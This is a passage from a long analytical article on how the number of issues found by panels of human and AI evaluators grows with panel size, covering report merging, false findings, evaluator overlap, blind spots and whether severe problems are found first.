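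After accounting for tasks and evaluators, 70.6% of the score variance remained. The control shows that chance differences between conversations are enough to produce a remainder of about that size, since a single evaluator from the identical set was about as reliable (0.297) as a single persona. Jung and Na attribute the remainder to diversity, with each persona approaching a task from its own angle, but the identical evaluators had no such differences.

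What the evaluators wrote reflected some of the traits in their assigned personas. More agreeable personas gained more trust in the chatbot during a conversation, and more neurotic ones had higher peaks of frustration, both with correlations of about 0.75. Extraversion had almost no relation to engagement. The discovery curve can evidently keep rising without such differences.

### Ranked panels

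Jung and Na built their panels from the top of a ranking instead of averaging over many orders. Each task has its own ranking, so averaging over 15 tasks reduces the effect of luck in any one order, but it doesn't remove a systematic advantage of the highest-ranked evaluators.

The evaluators in the control were all identical, so a ranking couldn't put the best ones first. The control's exponent was almost the same as that of the ranked panels, so the ranking probably had little effect on the exponent, unless the personas had an opposite effect of similar size. Jung and Na could check this by averaging their existing results over random orders.

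### The untested tail

Jung and Na suggest that the discovery curve reflects a power-law distribution of issues. Small panels would find the critical issues that are likely to come up in any session, and larger panels would gradually find a long tail of unusual cases. They present this as a hypothesis and did not measure the distribution. They also found that high-impact issues made up about 53% of the total at every panel size, which is hard to reconcile with small panels finding the critical issues first.

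A distribution without a power-law tail could produce almost the same curve. One example is a task with ten issues that have a detection probability of 0.4 and 200 that have a detection probability of 0.015.

| Evaluators | Jung and Na's fitted curve | Invented task with 210 issues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| 8 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| 16 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| 32 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
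| 128 | 222 | 181 |

From two to 32 evaluators, the two columns differ by less than 2%. On logarithmic axes, a straight line fitted to the invented counts for up to 32 evaluators has a slope of 0.72 and an *R*² of 0.999. At 128 evaluators, the fitted power law predicts more issues than the invented task contains.

The number of evaluators who reported each issue would help to distinguish the two distributions. With 32 evaluators, both imply about 60 issues reported by only one evaluator, but the power law implies about nine reported by exactly two, compared with 14 for the invented task. That difference is too small to separate them on one task, but it might be visible over all 15.

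Jung and Na argue that when separately configured evaluators report the same issue, their agreement is evidence that the chatbot really has the problem. If about 60 of the 85 issues on a typical task are singletons, reported by only one evaluator, no such agreement supports them. Agreement on the other 25 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the evaluators in a panel ran on the same underlying model and could share its mistakes.

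## How duplicate and false reports change the curve

Many of the issues that only one evaluator reported may be duplicates or mistakes rather than rare issues. A duplicate stays on the panel's list when nobody recognizes that it describes the same problem as another entry. Duplicates and mistakes both make the tail of rare issues look longer than it is, whereas careless merging can shorten it by combining separate issues.

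### Merging by text similarity

Jung and Na merged their reports with a standard procedure for grouping texts:

1. A model converts each report into an **embedding**, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A program compares the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
3. Each report starts as its own group. The program repeatedly joins the two most similar groups, where the similarity of two groups is the average over all pairs of reports between them.
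4. The joining stops when no two groups reach a chosen threshold, here 0.65. Each remaining group counts as one distinct issue.

Suppose three evaluators of the banking service write the following:

- "The error message doesn't explain how to correct the account number."
- "My transfer failed and I couldn't tell what to change."
- "The error message came only after I had entered the whole transfer."

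Suppose the first two reports have a similarity of 0.80, and the complaint about lateness has a similarity of 0.72 to the first and 0.62 to the second. The program joins the first two, whose average similarity to the lateness complaint is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.65, all three reports become one issue, and with 0.70 they become two. A threshold of 0.85 would leave three issues, although two of the reports describe the same problem.

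In Nielsen's test of a telephone banking system, the late message and the missing explanation were separate problems, and far more people noticed the first than the second. Merging them would leave one very common issue and remove a rare one from the tail. A team might then move the message to an earlier step and consider the issue fixed, even though customers would still not know what to correct.

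### How far the threshold moves the exponent

With 32 evaluators, merging removed 75% of Jung and Na's reports. They tried seven merging thresholds between 0.50 and 0.80, and the exponent ranged from 0.47 to 0.90. Stricter thresholds leave more reports separate, which raises the exponent. The last two columns show what each exponent would mean for a panel.

| Threshold | Exponent *b* | Issues found by 32 evaluators, as a multiple of one evaluator's | Doubling the issues multiplies the panel by |
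|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.65 | 0.69 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.70 | 0.76 | 13.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 22.6 | 2.2 |

Jung and Na chose a threshold of 0.65 after looking at the groups it produced. Across their recommended range of 0.60 to 0.70, the exponent still changes by 0.14, seven times the difference between their panels with and without personas. Comparing those two panels is fair as long as both used the same threshold. Comparing their exponent of 0.69 with one from a study that merged its reports differently is much less safe.

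Jung and Na acknowledge that a threshold of 0.65 sometimes merges related but distinct issues. They argue that this can only lower the counts, so their curve is a lower bound and the finding of sublinear growth is unaffected. The claim about counts holds only if these mergers are the only error, but the same threshold can also leave two differently worded reports of one problem separate, which raises the count.

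The exponent has no such bound, because its change depends on which issues the program fuses. In the banking table, fusing the singletons D and E lowered the local exponent from 0.50 to 0.37. If the program instead fuses A and B, which nearly everyone reported, the total for four evaluators is again five issues, but the average for a single evaluator falls from three to 2.25, and the exponent rises to 0.58.

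In Jung and Na's data, looser merging lowered the exponent, so merging rare issues with each other seems to have had the larger effect. If the merging threshold of 0.65 is too loose, the true exponent is probably above 0.69, and a team relying on 0.69 would expect too little from extra evaluators, whereas it would expect too much if the threshold is too strict.

Over-merging tends to push the exponent further below 1, so it can't guard against wrongly concluding that growth is sublinear. Any overlap between the evaluators' lists makes growth sublinear anyway, so the useful information is how far below 1 the exponent is.

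### Asking whether one fix would cure both

Paina and colleagues used similarity only to choose which pairs of bug reports to compare. They kept a pair if it scored high enough on any one of six kinds of similarity, such as overlapping line numbers, similar descriptions and shared names in the code. They then used a language model to judge whether fixing the root cause of one bug would also fix the other. Under this rule, the two problems with the banking message stay separate, because showing the message sooner would not add the missing explanation.

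Paina and colleagues tested the method on 307 findings from three projects, among which experts had confirmed 67 matching pairs. Of 17,177 possible pairs, 469 passed the filter, including all 67 true matches, so about six in seven of the pairs that looked alike in some respect were different bugs. This shows how often different problems resemble each other, but it doesn't estimate Jung and Na's error rate, because Paina and colleagues set the filter loosely on purpose. Over five runs, the language model's matches were correct 98.8% of the time on average, and it found 97.6% of the true ones.

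Those figures are for pairs, but a discovery curve counts groups. Paina and colleagues put reports in one group if a chain of matches connects them, even if the two ends of the chain don't match. A vague report such as "the error message is useless" could match both banking problems, so they would count as one. Similarly, 13 of the 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed merged with another once an AI agent's finding matched both.

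Reducing the 27,737 reports from ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna to 7,472 findings took about 20,300 merges. At the measured pair-error rates, roughly 240 of these would be wrong, and about 500 correct merges would be missing. The wrong merges would make the count about 3% too low, and the missing ones could make it up to 7% too high. Each missing merge can also leave a spurious singleton, and 500 would be about a sixth of the singletons that the fitted model implies. The real number is probably below 500, because a later run that matches both copies of a bug joins them.

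Careful merging is expensive. Judging 180,287 pairs for Luna cost $1,007, while the ten runs themselves cost about $150.

### When people do the merging

Bugs in code have file names and line numbers, which makes them easier to match than complaints about an interface. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) had 52 novice evaluators match the same problem descriptions, each using one of four techniques. The descriptions came from three studies in which users had thought aloud. One technique was to ask whether the problems had similar solutions, which is close to Paina and colleagues' rule. Another was to set priorities for the application's owner, and the other two used published schemes for analysing usability problems. The techniques led to different numbers of unique problems and different groupings.

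People also disagree when they use the same material. In another study, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices run usability tests and match the resulting problems, first individually and then in teams, while ten experts matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators about which problems existed was around 40%. Matching by individuals, teams and experts gave similar levels of disagreement between evaluators, but they disagreed fundamentally about which problems were alike. Two people can therefore get similar totals, and perhaps similar discovery curves, while grouping the same reports quite differently.

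Merging in a group may introduce its own bias. *Problems of consolidating usability problems* (2008) compared ten novices merging alone and together, and found that group merging reduced the number of problems and inflated the frequency and severity of some of them. It suggested that the novices gave in to persuasion and merged too leniently.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded that researchers should stop assuming that a correct matching exists and treat matching as a way of making sense of the problems. A team that takes this view can still draw a discovery curve, but the curve holds only for the rule used to merge reports. A developer who wants a list of repairs needs a different rule from a manager who wants to know which parts of the service cause trouble.

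### Errors that nobody repeats

False reports affect the curve even if duplicates are merged perfectly. A mistake that only one evaluator makes enters the list as a singleton. If every evaluator makes one such mistake, the number of false entries grows in proportion to the number of evaluators, while fewer real issues remain to be found. The table adds one unique false report per evaluator to the invented system with 100 issues.

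| Evaluators | Real issues | Real and false entries | False share | Local exponent, real issues only | Local exponent, all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 12% | – | – |
| 4 | 19.9 | 23.9 | 17% | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 29.4 | 37.4 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 41.7 | 57.7 | 28% | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 58.1 | 90.1 | 36% | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 78.0 | 142.0 | 45% | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 94.0 | 222.0 | 58% | 0.27 | 0.64 |

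The curve for real issues flattens as fewer remain to be found. With false reports included, the local exponent stays between 0.62 and 0.66 from four evaluators to 128, so the curve closely resembles a power law. About one false report in nine is enough to hide that the panel has found almost all the real issues.

This could matter for Jung and Na's curve, since they did not verify their issues. Between panel sizes of 16 and 32, each added evaluator reported about 11 issues, of which about two were new. If one of the 11 were a mistake that nobody else made, about half of the new issues would be false.

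Ecologists have the same difficulty when they identify individual animals from genetic samples. A misread sample looks like a new animal that never turns up again. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe how these "ghost" individuals inflate population estimates. Wrong matches had a similar effect when they searched the text of a huge computer-checked proof for places where one statement uses another. With a search that was right 81.8% of the time, the estimated number of uses was 1.22 times the true number.

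### What recurs in repeated security scans

Snyk, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws in code, has published some evidence on how often AI evaluators repeat their findings. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models on ten small JavaScript projects, five times each. They compared the results with 44 findings from the company's own tool, Snyk Code. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched this reference set, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 80 (50%) appeared in only one run and 22 (14%) in all five.

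In these counts, the discovery curve is much steeper for unmatched findings than for matched ones. Summed over the configurations and projects, unmatched findings rose from an average of 71 with one run to 161 with five, a local exponent of 0.51. Matched findings rose from at least 139 to 158, an exponent of 0.08 or less. Most of the findings that the repeated runs added were therefore outside the reference set.

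The additions may still be real flaws, because a match means only that Claude agreed with Snyk's product. In one project, all 25 runs reported a flaw that would let an attacker insert commands into a database query. Snyk Code had missed it, and Tal and colleagues think it is probably real. In another project, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw, but the code only wrote the query to a log, so no attack was possible. A false report can therefore recur as reliably as a true one, and a team can't tell them apart by counting how many evaluators agree.

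The scoring also exaggerates the contrast. A finding counted as matched if it named the right type of flaw, even if it gave the wrong location in the project. Two unmatched findings counted as the same only if they agreed on type, file and line. If a model reported the same flaw on line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next, the two reports would count as one finding if the type matched, but as two singletons if it didn't.

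The number of distinct unmatched findings also varied between models. Claude Opus 4.6, at its medium setting, produced only five, all of which appeared in at least two runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also at medium, produced 60, of which 37 appeared just once.

### A finite number of bugs

Paina and colleagues show what would happen if the list of findings never stopped growing. A program that does not change contains some finite number of bugs, *U*. If a panel's list has *K* distinct findings, at most *U* of them can be real, so

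false share of the list ≥ 1 − *U*/*K*

whenever *K* is larger than *U*. If a program has 100 bugs, at least a third of a list of 150 findings must be false, and at least 90% of a list of 1,000. As *K* grows without limit, the false share approaches 1.

The conclusion depends on unlimited growth, and ten runs can't distinguish an unlimited supply of findings from a very large one. It also assumes that duplicates are merged perfectly, because any that remain lengthen the list just as false reports do. Applying the formula to an actual list also requires an upper limit on *U*, which nobody has. Paina and colleagues estimated from the pace of past repairs that maintainers would eventually fix between about 13,000 and 748,000 of the bugs in their projects, depending on the curve they fitted. Luna's fitted curve reaches 34,600 findings after 1,000 runs. With 13,000 real bugs, at least 62% of those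 findings would be false, but with 748,000 they could all be real.

Single runs look much better than this limit might suggest. Paina and colleagues had a panel of language models check 100 findings from each of nine models, instructing the panel to write a demonstration that triggered each bug. The panel judged about 85% of the findings it reached a verdict on to be valid. One of the researchers also graded 180 of the 900 findings without knowing the panel's verdicts, and was stricter. The researcher confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43, which puts the valid share between 57% and 81%. The panel and the researcher reached opposite verdicts on nine findings, all of which the panel had accepted and the researcher rejected.

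Even when most findings in each run are valid, the valid share of the merged list can be much lower. The panel judged 89% of Luna's findings valid, which leaves about 290 false findings in an average run of 2,636. False findings would make up 4% of the ten-run list if every run made the same 290 mistakes, but 39% (2,900 findings) if no run repeated another's mistakes. Checking a sample of the findings that appeared in only one run would show which figure is closer.

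The bugs that maintainers had fixed offer a partial check on the effect of false reports. One run of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 found an average of 15.9% of these bugs, and five runs together found 26.7%, or 1.68 times as many. Over the same runs, the number of distinct findings grew by a factor of 1.96. The local exponents are 0.32 for the fixed bugs and 0.42 for all findings. The full list may have grown faster because of false reports, or because of real but obscure bugs that maintainers have not yet fixed. In both cases, the extra runs found many real bugs that a single run had missed.

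A team could discard every finding that only one evaluator reported, but it would lose some real bugs and keep the mistakes that evaluators share. Testing each finding directly avoids both problems. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) did this for short instructions that might improve an AI model's performance, counting an instruction only if adding it repeatedly changed the model's behaviour. For software bugs, Paina and colleagues' panel charged about 86 cents per finding. At that price, checking all 7,472 of Luna's findings would cost about $6,400, more than 40 times as much as the runs that produced them.

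## How overlap between evaluators limits discovery

Even when reports are merged perfectly and none are false, another evaluator can add little. The evaluators may keep noticing the same few issues, which is called **redundancy** and slows discovery. They may also share a **blind spot**, a set of issues that no evaluator of their kind can notice, so the list stays incomplete however many such evaluators are added.

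Suppose a banking service has 20 issues and every evaluator reports six of them on average. The table compares three panels.

- On the even panel, each issue has a detection probability of 0.3.
- On the redundant panel, five issues on the login page have a probability of 0.9 and the other 15 have 0.1.
- The blind panel consists of AI agents that look only at screenshots. They find each of 15 issues with probability 0.4, but the other five affect only customers who use a screen reader and don't show in any screenshot.

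| Evaluators | Even panel | Redundant panel | Blind panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 15.0 |

Two independent evaluators who each report an issue with probability *p* both report it with probability *p*², so their lists share Σ*p*² issues on average. They share 1.8 issues on the even panel and 4.2 on the redundant one, where the second evaluator adds only 1.8 new issues. Even independent runs of one AI model can overlap heavily, because the same issues are easy for all of them to detect.

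The blind panel does better than the redundant one at first, but its failure is harder to see. After 20 evaluators, the redundant panel still has about four singletons, which suggests that more issues remain. The blind panel has almost none, so its list looks complete even though a quarter of the issues are missing. A twenty-first screenshot agent would add almost nothing, but one tester with a 0.4 chance of noticing each screen-reader issue would add two on average.

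Suppose one kind of evaluator finds an issue with probability *p* and another kind finds it with probability *q*. A mixed pair then shares Σ*pq* issues on average. Since *pq* is never more than the average of *p*² and *q*², this overlap is no larger than the average overlap of the two same-kind pairs. A mixed pair can still find fewer issues than two evaluators of the better kind if the other kind finds few issues.

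### The evaluator effect

Usability researchers have found that overlap between human evaluators is often low. In *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies of three methods: inspection against usability principles, step-by-step walkthroughs of a task, and tests in which users think aloud. Evaluators who used the same method on the same interface reported markedly different problems. This was true for both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems.

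Hertzum and Jacobsen's measure, **any-two agreement**, divides the number of problems two evaluators both reported by the number that at least one of them reported, then averages the result over all pairs. In the banking table with four evaluators, four pairs share two issues out of four and two pairs share one out of five, so the agreement is 40%. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* reports that they considered kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, but found it unsuitable. Kappa also requires the number of problems both evaluators missed, which nobody knows.

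MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports that agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across studies. If two evaluators report equally many issues and their agreement is *J*, their combined list is 2/(1 + *J*) times as long as either one's. This ratio determines the local exponent between one evaluator and two.

| Any-two agreement | Two lists combined, as a multiple of one | Local exponent |
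|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| 17% | 1.71 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 1.43 | 0.51 |
| 65% | 1.21 | 0.28 |

Some of the disagreement arises because evaluators see different things. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* reports average agreement of about 17% in studies where evaluators could use different methods, tasks and users. But evaluators also disagree when they analyse the same material. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Of the 93 problems they detected, 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. That 46% is about 43 problems, or almost 11 per evaluator, which is the average number of new problems the fourth evaluator added. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen's later study, *What you get is what you see* (2014), had nine experienced professionals analyse videos of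 moderated sessions. On average, each reported 33% of the pooled problems.

Low overlap between evaluators is a problem for a company that hires one evaluator and treats the list as a verdict on its product. Another evaluator would have produced a substantially different list, which might have led to a different redesign. If different people evaluate the old and new versions, the company can't easily tell whether the problems changed or only the evaluators did. The same disagreement is useful to a panel that collects issues, because each evaluator can add issues the others missed.

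Low agreement helps discovery only if evaluators find different real problems, because false reports and unmerged duplicates also lower agreement. Only one of the studies reviewed in MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* explained how its researchers decided that two descriptions meant the same problem. The lowest average agreement among those studies, 4%, may therefore make the evaluators' discoveries look more different than they were.

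### Coding agents and maintainers

Repeated runs of a coding agent differ about as much as human evaluators do. In the bug-finding study by Paina and colleagues, on average, 57% of the findings from one GPT-5.6 Luna run also appeared in another. For Muse Spark 1.3, the share was 63%. If the runs produce similar numbers of findings, these shares correspond to any-two agreement of about 40% and 46%, well within the human range.

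The agents' findings overlapped far less with the maintainers' fixes than with each other. For each type of bug, Paina and colleagues calculated the share of one Luna run's findings that another run also made, and divided it by the share of the bugs fixed by maintainers that a run found. If a run finds 60% of another run's bugs of some type but 10% of those the maintainers fixed, the ratio is 6. Across 28 types, the median ratio was 6.3 and the lowest was 2.9. Mistaken findings that recur between runs raise the ratio because they can't match a real fix, but they seem too few to explain a sixfold difference.

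The maintainers' fixes also had a different mix of bug types from the agents' findings. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the fixes. Failures to handle some supported variant of an input made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. The difference may be partly due to the conditions needed to observe the bugs.

| What it takes to observe the failure | Maintainers' fixes | Agents' findings |
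|---|---|---|
| A particular input | 74.3% | 83.9% |
| A particular environment, such as one platform | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| A person looking at the output or using the interface | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Timing, simultaneous tasks or heavy load | 6.8% | 4.6% |

The agents mainly read code, whereas users run the program on many machines and look at the results. The agents can find some of the bugs in the last three rows, but every agent configuration reported a smaller share of them than the maintainers fixed. Paina and colleagues suggest that tools that run software the way users do might find more of the bugs maintainers care about.

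The models tended to find and miss the same bugs, which limited how much switching to another model helped. In one comparison, when all nine Luna runs found a bug that maintainers later fixed, other models found it 87% of the time. When none of the nine runs found such a bug, other models found it only 5% of the time, though that is enough for another model to add something. If the other models had found the same number of bugs of each type at random, the rate would have been 12% to 17% regardless of Luna's results.

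The configurations also did poorly on the same projects. One project, sqlglot, parses database queries and accounts for 512 of the 2,457 fixed bugs. No configuration found more than 8.2% of those 512, while average recall was above 40% on two other projects. A team that pools several models on a project like sqlglot could still miss most of the bugs its maintainers will fix.

### Pooling systems that work differently

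If changing the model adds little, changing the method may add more. *The History Is the Detector* compares four AI security scanners on an old version of wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library. The study's own scanner, BugStone-E2E, searches for patterns learned from past security fixes. The other three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa. Release notes for later wolfSSL versions identified 64 vulnerabilities that were already in the old code.

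BugStone-E2E found 33 of the 64 vulnerabilities with one language model, and running a second model on the same candidate locations raised the total to 35. Three other scanners found 22, 15 and 3. Together they found eight that BugStone-E2E had missed with both models, which brought the pooled total to 43. Comparing these eight with the two added by the second model isn't quite even, because three scanners had more chances to contribute than one model.

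None of the scanners found the other 21. If their successes had been independent, the four scanners would have missed only about 14, so they tended to miss the same ones. Four of the 21 are in hand-written assembly code and a header file that none of the scanners could parse. Another involves reusing a number that should be new for each encrypted record. BugStone-E2E looks for dangerous operations at single places in the code, but this flaw exists only across a sequence of records. None of the scanner's rules describes the flaw, so running it again would not find it.

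For the other 16, the comparison can't distinguish a blind spot from a low chance of detection. It also covers only one program, counts only vulnerabilities the vendor disclosed, and credits a scanner for naming the right function even if it misidentified the cause. BugStone-E2E may not lead on other software, but the eight extra finds are a good reason to pool different scanners on this program.

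A blind spot can also come from missing information. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) searched for flaws in the firmware and hardware designs that check a computer's software as it starts up. One such program, Caliptra, accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller was privileged. An evaluator who doesn't know which callers the project trusts has little reason to see this as a flaw. MJOLNIR gives its agents a short description of each project's trusted parts and likely attacks, and a separate agent answers questions about the design.

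MJOLNIR found 10 of 34 known bugs in Caliptra with the model Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the best simpler agent using that model found seven. With the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, MJOLNIR found 17 and the best simpler agent found 12. MJOLNIR also divides and reviews the work differently, so its lead can't be credited to the project information alone. With Flash, its first agents found 18 of the bugs, but its reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight of them. If a reviewer always rejects the same kind of true report, the whole panel will miss that kind of issue, however varied the evaluators are.

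Even with this information, single runs left much to find. Across five runs with Flash, 16 of 25 issues appeared in only one run.

### AI and experts on the same screens

*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with usability experts on two phone apps, one for renting a home and one for learning a language. GPT-4 and the experts saw the same screenshots and used the same ten usability principles. Five experts evaluated each app independently. The researchers pooled the reports from GPT-4, the experts and five trained research assistants, then removed those they judged not to be problems.

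| | Rental app | Language app |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the pooled list | 133 | 113 |
| One expert, on average | 18% | 17% |
| Five experts pooled | 57% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 73% | 77% |

GPT-4 found more problems than five experts combined, though the list of known problems includes GPT-4's own findings and omits any that everyone missed. The researchers also judged that 95 of GPT-4's reports were not problems, compared with nine of the experts' reports.

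The experts' lists overlapped little, so going from one expert to five multiplied the number of problems found by 3.2 on the rental app and 3.7 on the language app (local exponents of 0.72 and 0.81). GPT-4's lists overlapped much more. Over three months, new runs found about 94% of the issues in its first list again, so a second list of the same length could add only about 6%. The contrast with Luna's 57% shows that redundancy depends heavily on the task and the instructions, not just on using one model. Part of the difference may also come from how the two studies matched their reports.

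Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found no real problems that GPT-4 or the human evaluators had missed, but they added 43 false positives. All three models are old, and the researchers tested them with instructions written for GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence of how newer models would complement each other.

Across the two apps, the experts found 11 of the 13 problems that involved several screens, and GPT-4 found six. One expert noticed that the language app used "courses", "collections", "lessons" and "sessions" inconsistently across screens. GPT-4 tended to treat each screen separately, despite instructions to consider them in order. It did much better than the experts on visual design, finding small differences in spacing and font size. For these apps, an expert who concentrated on consistency between screens would probably have added more than another run of GPT-4.

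### Expertise and personas

Jung and Na conclude that a panel's composition matters more than its size. Their eight expert personas raised issues in 114 categories, while their seven novice personas raised issues in 60. The difference in group size explains little of this gap. At their exponent of 0.69, adding an eighth novice would increase the novices' total from 60 to about 66.

One pair of conversations shows how expertise could change which issues an evaluator can find. Both users had intermittent timeout errors. In the first message, the expert named the two components involved and said the errors clustered every six or seven hours. The novice gave no technical details. A chatbot that would misread the expert's data can still give the novice a sound generic answer, so the novice may never see that flaw. But the novice's conversation tests whether the chatbot can help someone who doesn't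 know which details matter.

The two totals don't show how much the groups overlapped. If the experts also raised all 60 of the novices' categories, the novices added no new categories. If the experts raised none of them, the two groups together covered 174. A team choosing between a ninth expert and a first novice needs to know the overlap more than either total.

A smaller experiment tested the personas themselves, with eight evaluators on each of three tasks under four conditions.

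| Condition | Reports per session |
|---|---|
| Structured personas | 13.2 |
| One evaluator repeated eight times | 12.8 |
| Simple personas | 9.0 |
| No persona | 8.6 |

The structured evaluators had detailed personality profiles, a memory of the session and an emotional state that changed as they talked. They filed 47% more reports than the simple personas. But eight copies of one structured evaluator filed almost as many, so the gain seems to come from the detailed set-up rather than differences between the personas. The comparison also counts reports rather than distinct issues, so the eight copies could file 12.8 reports each and still repeat one another far more than eight different personas do. Merging duplicate reports in each condition would test this directly. In the full-scale control without personas, the discovery exponent was nearly the same as with them.

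Giving evaluators different persona labels doesn't guarantee that they will evaluate differently either. Expert personas normally gave scores 0.35 standard deviations lower than novice personas did on these three tasks, but the gap fell to 0.02 when a weaker model played the users.

Of the participants who read the AI evaluators' diaries, 41% said the AI had found issues they missed, and 19% said they had found issues the AI missed. Each participant compared one conversation of their own with three diaries, so the AI evaluators had more chances to find issues. Some of the "missed" issues may never have come up in the participant's conversation. The answers suggest that people and AI evaluators can complement each other, but they don't measure how many distinct issues each would add.

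### Why effective votes don't measure discovery

Researchers who study voting panels summarize dependence in a single number. Suppose *k* judges are equally variable and any two have errors with correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of one judge. For *m* independent judges it would be 1/*m* times as large. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

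Nine judges are worth nine votes if *r* is 0 and one vote if *r* is 1. As *k* grows, the number of votes they are worth approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. Multiplying the formula by *r* gives the Spearman–Brown formula, but there the correlation comes from the quality the judges are trying to measure, while here it comes from mistakes they share.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula to nine AI models from seven families. In its main test, each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three datasets.

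All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%.

When a panel collects issues, one evaluator is enough to put an issue on the list. The nine models look much better by this standard than by majority vote, since at least one of them was right on 949 of the 1,000 items. This doesn't make them good judges, because nobody would know which answer to believe without checking. A team that collects issues also has to check them, but it can investigate a report that only one evaluator filed, which a majority vote would discard.

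The three panels reviewing the banking service show how far the two measures can diverge. If each reported issue counts as a vote, the correlation between evaluators' votes across all 20 issues is 0.57 on the redundant panel and 0.14 on the blind one. Nine evaluators are then worth 1.6 effective votes on the redundant panel and 4.2 on the blind one. Yet the nine evaluators on the redundant panel find about 14 issues, while two independent evaluators with the same average probability of finding an issue would find about 10. Adding evaluators to the redundant panel will eventually uncover all 20 issues, but the blind panel can never find more than 15, despite its higher number of effective votes.

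A real team couldn't calculate these correlations anyway. They depend on all 20 issues, including the ones that nobody has reported.

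## Whether the most serious issues are found first

Small panels find common issues first, which follows from the detection probabilities alone. They find serious issues first only if serious issues are easier to detect than trivial ones.

The most serious issues are not always found first. In Nielsen's telephone banking test, far more specialists noticed that an error message came late than noticed that it lacked an explanation. The missing explanation is arguably the worse problem, because it can stop a transfer altogether, while the late message wastes the customer's time.

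### Severity in usability tests

Virzi's tests of a calendar and a voicemail system are the best-known evidence that severe problems are found first. In a review, MeasuringU reports that severity and the number of users affected had a correlation of 0.46 in Virzi's data, and that the first five participants encountered virtually all the severe problems.

Nielsen and Landauer contrast this with Nielsen's heuristic evaluations, in which evaluators inspected an interface themselves instead of watching users. They too were more likely to find severe problems than minor ones, "though not much more so". The method may explain the difference. In a user test, a problem is recorded only if a user runs into it and the observer realizes what happened. Severe problems could be easier for the observer to notice, because a user who gives up is more noticeable than one who hesitates, but an evaluator inspecting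 the interface has no user reactions to observe.

This can't explain Lewis's 1994 result, because he also used data from user tests. Fifteen people worked with a word processor, a spreadsheet, a calendar and a mail program, and the correlation between severity and frequency was only 0.06. Lewis recommended treating the two as independent. His data appear to come from the office package that Nielsen and Landauer also analysed, where about half the problems affected only one user. With so many problems tied at the lowest frequency, a relation with severity would be hard to see.

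Most of the numbers in a 2004 study seem to contradict Lewis, although MeasuringU counts the study as support for him. The study, Law and Hvannberg's *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*, tested 17 users, in four languages, on an online platform for exchanging teaching materials. Two evaluators listed 88 problems and rated each as minor, moderate or severe.

| Severity | Problems | Average detection probability | Users needed to find 80% |
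|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 25 | 0.10 | 15 |
| Moderate | 40 | 0.13 | – |
| Severe | 23 | 0.21 | 9 to 10 |

Law and Hvannberg found that severe problems were significantly easier to find than the others, but they also report a correlation of only 0.10 between severity and detection, which they call not significant. That calculation can't have treated each problem as one observation, because its 381 degrees of freedom imply 383 observations and there were only 88 problems. Across those 88 problems, the published averages and counts give a correlation of about 0.37, not far below Virzi's.

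Even with this relation, five users would have missed about a third of the severe problems. Five of the 23 severe problems were each found with only one user, including a fault that let people request a forgotten password with an invalid username. Some problems may affect only certain kinds of user. Nine of the severe problems appeared in only one language group, five only with experienced users, and another five only with novices. However, the language groups had between three and seven members, so some of these patterns could be due to chance.

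### What the raters know

Part of the disagreement between studies could come from how people rate severity. Nielsen later advised evaluators to consider a problem's frequency, impact and persistence. Ratings that follow this advice will be related to frequency partly by definition. Raters asked to judge only impact may still be influenced by frequency if they remember which problems kept coming up.

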